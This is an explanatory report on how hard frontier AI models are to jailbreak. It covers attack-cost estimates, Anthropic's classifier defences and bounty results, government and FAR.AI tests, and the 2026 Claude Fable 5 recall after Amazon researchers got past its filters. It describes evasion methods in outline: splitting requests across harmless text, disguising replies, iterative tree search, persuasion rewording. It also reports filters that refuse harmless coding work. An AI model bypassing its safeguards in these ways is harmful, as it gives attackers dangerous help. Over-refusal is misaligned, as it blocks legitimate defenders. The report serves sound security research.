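Forecasts much further ahead are less reliable. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts. If that is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will eventually underestimate a persistent attacker. The evidence comes from small open models, and most of the experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which a chat user cannot do.

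All these calculations assume an attacker that doesn't learn from the model's responses. Hughes and colleagues tested circuit breaking with this kind of attack, and 10,000 random variations worked on 52% of their requests. A tester can't assume that the remaining requests are safe, because a request that fails in 10,000 independent attempts could still have a one-in-a-million chance of working on each attempt. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against the same defence with an attacker that learned from each response.

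### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had some of the most extensive adaptive testing of any published defence. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content the system should allow and which it should block. The rules might allow high-school chemistry but block the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and replies for each category. The developers then create more samples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

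The developers train two filters on this material. One examines the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new kind of misuse appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that would get the system to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gave them the questions and described the system's design. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the most successful participant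 got answers to six questions, using several techniques.

That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was partway to the system that refuses everything. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs by 23.7%. These are good results, but the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype. The 4.4% comes from a prepared set of prompts, some of which were written to get past filters, but none were revised in response to these particular filters.

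In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected model online and let the public adapt their attacks as they tried to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. By the end of the week, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

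The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated persistent users and fixed weaknesses. The result shows that the filters did not stop every universal jailbreak, but they may still have made one hard to find.

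Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a technique that works on only some of the questions still exposes a worrying gap. Anthropic reasons that a novice building a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. If a project required ten detailed answers and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. But attackers can retry and combine techniques, and someone with expertise may need only one missing answer, so Willison's objection is stronger for those attackers than for the novice.

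### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent when read without the question. Anthropic responded by using one filter to check the prompt and reply together. In the final system, a lightweight detector on the model's internal activity passes only about 5.5% of traffic to this larger filter. The detector and the filter make different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

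Anthropic compared four versions. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost relative to original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
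| Prompt and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system is much cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals from the 0.38% measured in 2025, but the fall is about a third when the new system is compared with the original design as rebuilt for this study.

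The improvement in robustness is less certain than the cost figures. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing no more than one. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but people reuse and refine their ideas. The testers, questions and payments also varied between versions.

The time testers took to find attacks is also suggestive. They found four attacks that got the original design to answer all eight questions, which by their own estimates took an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack on the first replacement, after 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability they found in the final system took 30 hours to find and did not get it to answer all eight.

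Even a successful attack may yield poor answers. Anthropic gave a model a test of graduate-level science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had defeated the original filters. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. That is a real drawback for an attacker who needs accurate instructions, but the difference between the two suggests that a better disguise might lower the score less.

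How strongly a failure to find jailbreaks supports a defence depends on who did the testing. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme made 569,000 attempts on the version with two filters in sequence, and none found a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. For the final system, Anthropic reports no universal jailbreak after 198,000 attempts, about a third as many as participants made on the two-filter version.

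## What tests of released systems have found

Government testers and independent researchers have also attacked systems that the public can use, or versions close to release. They have found very large differences between systems, and opposite results on the same model depending on how they looked for jailbreaks.

### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 summarises two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that often works with developers. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they attacked. Jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

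Jailbreaking at least some systems now takes more effort than it used to. The institute compared jailbreaks of two systems, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a technique that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. That is about 40 times the effort, but the comparison covers only one pair of systems, and the ten minutes exclude the work of discovering the public technique. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

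Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. Davies put the time needed to jailbreak a system at about five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute says such gaps can arise because a developer builds a filter for only one subject, or because a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without turning away honest users. Recent systems from different companies vary just as widely. Some can be broken with basic public jailbreaks, while others take specialists many hours.

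Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are especially hard to protect. Users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. Davies found these models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models using data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

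In April 2026 the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how effective the final version was.

Claude Fable 5 seems to have taken longer to jailbreak on the harder tasks. SC Media reported that the institute got it to comply with single requests within a few hours and to take multi-step actions after about two days, but did not get it to complete a long task. These results were interim and are not comparable with the institute's other tests. Anthropic's public bug bounty, which paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, had produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, which turned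 up two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

### Testers with inside information

The institute also attacked GPT-5.6 while OpenAI was preparing to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

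The testers had information that a criminal would lack: the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the AI model that checks replies, and the filters' immediate verdict on each attempt. That feedback makes it much easier to improve an attack step by step, so someone using the public service would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

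OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The final result covers only this attack, which OpenAI had already studied.

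OpenAI's monitoring system also misses some high-risk cases even without a clever attack. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find, which is a version of the economic guarantee.

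### The price of a ready-made attack

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe a toolkit of 67 techniques, drawn mostly from published research, public code and online forums. A program can combine these techniques into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

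The researchers wrote 72 forbidden requests for each of five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in any one subject. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it from any subject where it worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 different requests before running the remaining attacks on the full set.

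| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent querying a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies it spent about $3,700 in total. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who stops at the first success. They assume this attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. They also account for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer chances than ten separate ideas.

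By this second method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four subjects where the random search found one. An attacker who skips the screening pays between $719 and $954. The models rank in the same order across these estimates, but the order of the subjects changes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts cyberattacks at $24 by the simple average, which makes them Grok's cheapest subject, but they are the most expensive of the four by the second method.

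The announcement also overstates the result of the $58 attack on Grok 4.5, which it describes as extracting harmful information in every subject. The full results contain no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

For the two models in which they found no universal jailbreak, the researchers could calculate only a minimum cost of finding one. If more than about 0.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would have at least a 95% chance of including one. From this the researchers infer that finding a universal jailbreak with their method, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 on average. They give the same minimum for Grok 4.5 in biology. Because the minimum depends on how many combinations the researchers tried, it cannot be used to rank the models in which they found no universal jailbreak.

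### What a clean result is worth

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its release and found no universal jailbreak, although the institute had found them in every round of its own testing. FAR.AI also found none for GPT-5.5, which the institute had jailbroken in six hours.

These results are compatible. OpenAI had changed its safeguards in the meantime, and the institute had inside information, at least for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI also left out every attack that adjusts to the model's responses, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

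Even for the attacks that FAR.AI did include, finding none that worked in 1,000 combinations doesn't rule out a large number of successes. Up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million.

The minimum cost of $14,200 also applies only to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. Six hours of work by an expert who charges $200 an hour, for example, would cost $1,200, less than a tenth as much.

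Grading errors could also hide some jailbreaks. A human check of 600 of the replies found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If those errors fell evenly on all attacks, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count as universal. This matters more for Grok's and Gemini's totals than for the totals of zero, because human checkers found no successful attacks in 100 random replies each from GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model.

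The clean result is still informative because the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two leading models. Someone with only public techniques will get much further with Grok 4.5 than with Fable 5. But FAR.AI's test is little evidence that a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal would fail.

Counts of jailbreaks also depend on the definition. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its launch day. The number was 91 for the earlier Opus 4.8. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, but its definition excludes an attack that works on half the requests in a subject. A company that collects jailbreaks might well count such an attack.

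### A newer model that may be weaker

0DIN's numbers fell with each new Claude model, from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 and then 11. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that the trend may since have reversed. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation.

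All three models faced two kinds of attack in full. In a tree search, an attacking model repeatedly refines its most promising prompts based on the replies. In a persuasion attack, the attacking model rewords the request only once, for example by appealing to authority. Five AI judges from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated the reply as harmful.

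| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The first three rows give the share of attempts that succeeded, where an attempt is one request under one kind of attack. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts. Excluding those attempts, tree search worked on Fable 5 nearly as often as on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from not answering. Not answering still protects the public, but the model could also fail to answer more honest users, which the study did not measure.

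The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a serious limitation, because a better attacker could explain some or all of the increase. Franco tested that model some months after the others, with a newer attacking model because the first was no longer the strongest available. The program that guided the tree search had also changed.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved both attacks by similar amounts. Instead, successes by persuasion rose 18-fold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while those by tree search rose by about three-quarters. But a newer attacker model might have improved mainly at persuasion. Franco also writes that the gap in tree search falls to exactly zero when attempts without a reply are excluded, which the study's figures of 9.74% and 12.07% contradict. Franco has not repeated the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker, which would show whether the change of attacker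 explains the rise.

The ranking also depends on how many judges must confirm a jailbreak. Fable 5 did best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 would rank below Fable 5.1 if one or two judges were enough.

Anthropic's own tests offer some support for a decline. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a version of the same underlying model without some of Fable's extra safeguards gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published comparable outside tests of its successor, Fable 5.2.

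Franco's hundreds of successes against Fable 5 do not contradict FAR.AI's finding of no successes. Many involved subjects FAR.AI did not test, such as misinformation and market manipulation. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 9.24% against Opus 4.8. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as simple codes, on both models. The disguises worked in at most 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts per model, far less often than the tree search.

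### Hours, dollars and success rates

Without an agreed measure, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

In early July, after Anthropic had withdrawn and re-released the model, security researcher Vitto Rivabella claimed another successful jailbreak in a post on X. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) attributed the story to online rumours, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim.

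Anthropic is developing its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. According to Quartz (2026), the draft has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily someone could discover the jailbreak. Figures in hours and dollars mostly measure ease of discovery.

The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is an easy measure to understand, but it depends on the expert's skill, prior knowledge and access to the system. It also applies only to the first discovery, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak.

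Dollar costs are easier to reproduce because the search is automated. But FAR.AI's figures cover only what the provider charges for queries, not the labour of building the toolkit. If a company halved its prices without changing its safeguards, its model would appear half as expensive to break.

A jailbreak success rate depends on the requests, the judges and the number of tries, and an average can hide large differences between kinds of misuse. Franco's average of 8.19% for Fable 5.1 includes rates of 45.6% for psychological manipulation and about 1% for cybersecurity.

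None of these measures shows how much an attacker gains. FAR.AI's graders checked that replies were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Earlier research found that a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, as the disguises did in Anthropic's tests of its filters. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and OpenAI's result of 83.0% against 83.6% is consistent with this. OpenAI's method comes closest to measuring harm, because it counts the tasks an attacker completes with the jailbreak.

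### Evidence from real misuse

There is little public evidence from real cases about whether criminals benefit from jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues cite reports that a US Army Green Beret used AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas, that the terrorist group Boko Haram uses leading models, and that a state used AI in cyberattacks. They also cite a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped mass shooters.

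These reports indicate that dangerous people use AI systems, but not how often those people needed a jailbreak. The institute's testers found that some systems answered some malicious requests without one. Developers also learn only of the misuse that they or the police detect, so the known cases leave out successful jailbreaks that went unnoticed and may not be typical.

Timm and colleagues argue that if one model refuses to help attackers, they can try others until one does. If so, strong safeguards on Fable 5 protect the public only from what Fable 5 can do that its weaker rivals cannot. The institute adds that Fable 5's lead is temporary, since the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly. In its view, strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay cheap and widespread misuse, giving defenders time to prepare.

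## The 2026 dispute over making Claude Fable 5 jailbreak-proof

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards. According to news reports, officials then told the company to make the model impossible to jailbreak before it could return. Fable 5 returned on July 1, although nobody had shown that it met that condition.

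### The release and the recall

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected.

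On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials and shared a report on the jailbreak. Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the government then acted reluctantly. According to Fortune (2026), officials called export controls a last resort, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

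The order arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

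*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by Ben Hayum of the think tank Center for a New American Security, says the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. Ten days before the directive, the president had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models, which deliberately avoided a licensing system.

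### What the Amazon researchers found

Most public information about the research comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic gave the paper. She runs the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic is not paying her. But Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and she believed no other outside expert had seen it.

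In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris says this was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

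Anthropic calls it a minor bypass that reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5.

In its first statement, on June 12, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws. In its June 30 account, it mentioned the exploit code but still described the whole episode as routine defensive work. That description is hard to reconcile with the list of blocked activities Anthropic published soon afterwards, which includes developing exploits. In that one case the model seems to have done something its filters were meant to prevent, so "jailbreak" is a fair word for it, even if the result gave attackers nothing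 new.

The experiment that Moussouris describes relies on known and planted flaws, so it can show that a reworded request gets past a filter but not whether the same rewording would lead the model to obscure flaws that only a Mythos-class system could find. That second question probably mattered most to officials. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any ability to find such obscure flaws.

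### What officials asked for

The administration gave several reasons for acting. An official says in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

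Another reason for the restrictions was the suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that it was unclear which organisation this was, how it got in and how the White House knew. If the suspicion was correct, better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have solved this problem.

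Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, asked whether objective security concerns were behind this limit.

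Wired first reported in mid-June that the White House wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks, and said that this might not be possible. Other outlets repeated the report, some carelessly. For example, Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, cites Wired for the claim that officials made complete resistance a condition of release, but describes Fable as not yet released.

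Zhang Yaqi's (张雅琦) Chinese-language summary of the press reports, *白宫向Anthropic摊牌* ("The White House confronts Anthropic"), gives a more limited version. Officials said on June 18 that Anthropic had to fix the weakness the government had identified and stop arguing that the risk was exaggerated. They also wanted it to keep testing all its most advanced models for jailbreaks and report what it found. The National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that users could get around the safeguards on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. But the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) said they lacked the staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model, so the work fell to Anthropic.

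A company can fix one weakness and keep looking for others, but it can't show that none are left. No official appears to have made the stronger demand in public, and the White House declined to comment, so it is unclear whether anyone meant it literally.

### Whether anyone could have complied

Anthropic answered that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, because it had just filed to sell shares to the public and the order had taken its newest product off the market.

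People without that interest largely agreed that perfect resistance is impossible. Hayum argues that a model learns the line between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and that no model generalises perfectly, so attackers will always find mistakes. This is a good reason to expect jailbreaks, but it doesn't prove that they are inevitable. Hayum also points to a method the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026, which refines an attack using only the system's visible responses and makes closed models easier to break. NIST announced Vassilev's impossibility proof on the day Fable 5 came out. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

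Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI had already made similar admissions about prompt injection in December 2025. The agency warned that it might never be possible to prevent such attacks completely, and OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Both recommended limiting the damage a successful attack can do. That advice is less useful when the harm comes from the text of a reply to a malicious user.

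Moussouris objected to the demand for a different reason. A model has to recognise a fault in code to repair it, so she argued that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They wrote that other models, some freely downloadable, could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is better evidence of how defenders use such models than of what Amazon found.

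In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) wrote that users had bypassed the model's safeguards almost at once. Anthropic disputed one such public claim. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company found Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general, already public information.

### How the recall ended

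On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

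By then Anthropic had trained a new filter aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the replies that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers at CAISI, the government's own testers, tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This assessment covered both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were used in the version the government had just forced off the market.

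The 99% figure falls well short of a guarantee, because an attacker can keep trying. It also covers only the reported technique.

The improvement also inconvenienced honest users. Anthropic admits that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and hands them to Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She expects other American developers to tighten their filters too, to avoid being singled out. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many more requests the filter now flags, so outsiders cannot judge whether the improvement justified the added disruption.

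Anthropic is also preparing for people to keep finding jailbreaks. It has promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It is setting up a team to monitor reports of important jailbreaks around the clock, and has opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit them.

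### A scale for severity

The two sides had argued for more than two weeks about how serious one jailbreak was, without an agreed way to measure severity. Hayum and Anthropic each proposed a measure, within days of each other. Each proposal has four criteria, and the two sets partly overlap.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the abilities it unlocks, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
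| How many different tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | – |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long tasks as well as single replies? | – | Depth |

Anthropic's scale has five levels, from 0 for merely informative findings to 4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on each criterion and add the scores to get a first rating. One criterion, capability gain, measures what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's knowledge of hacking, and another, ease of weaponization, measures how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could give experts new capabilities and still be very awkward to use.

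Assessors can raise the first rating but not lower it. They might raise it if the model found a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, even by an unreliable method, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak. Anthropic called the version it published in July an early draft, and no later version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a zero overall, without further assessment. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak in that report would get a zero, even if it worked on many tasks and was widely known. The score then depends almost entirely on which other models and tools the assessor uses for comparison. In this case Anthropic chose them, and it had a great deal to gain from a low score.

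A moving baseline can also have odd effects. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less severe because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, even though the public would be in more danger. The lower rating is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak a developer should fix first, but a regulator also has to consider the total danger, which the scale doesn't measure.

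### Absolute and graded rules

A rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would have kept Fable 5 off the market, along with every other leading chat system the UK institute has tested. The June order applied only to Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though the institute had found a universal jailbreak for it that April. If the rule applied to every company, it would allow only systems restricted enough to check completely, such as those that choose from a list of approved replies.

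Regulators would have trouble enforcing a requirement that models be jailbreak-proof, since no amount of testing proves compliance. Officials were asking Anthropic to look for jailbreaks and disclose them, but if every confirmed jailbreak could lead to a recall, companies would have good reason to do neither.

Under a graded rule, a regulator would have to measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how much time or money it takes to find, how fast the developer detects and repairs it, and how much legitimate work the safeguards block. Anthropic's scale mainly covers the first two. The regulator would also need to set a threshold in advance. Hayum recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and choose a response based on its severity, ranging from a repair to identity checks to withdrawal.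 Warner and Anthropic both want Congress to pass a law governing such decisions, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

The Fable 5 case set no threshold that another developer could use. The government has not said which results led it to lift the controls, or whether a filter that stopped 95% of attempts would have been enough.

The impossibility of perfect safeguards can be a reason to withhold a model, depending on what a jailbreak would unlock. Suppose a jailbreak takes an expert a month to find. Few people would object to the release if the jailbreak unlocks only a list of flaws that any scanner can detect, but a month may be far too little protection if it unlocks a working attack on a power grid. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public because of what criminals could do with it. It defended Fable 5 by claiming that the safeguards reduced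 the risk to about that of models already on sale. Testers can check such a claim without ruling out every jailbreak.

The government also had an argument based on degrees of risk. The official who wanted the model locked down until federal systems were stronger was asking for a delay of weeks. A jailbreak does less damage once its likely targets have fixed their flaws, so a short delay could be justified even for a model with excellent safeguards, if someone can say which systems need repairs and when the repairs will be finished.
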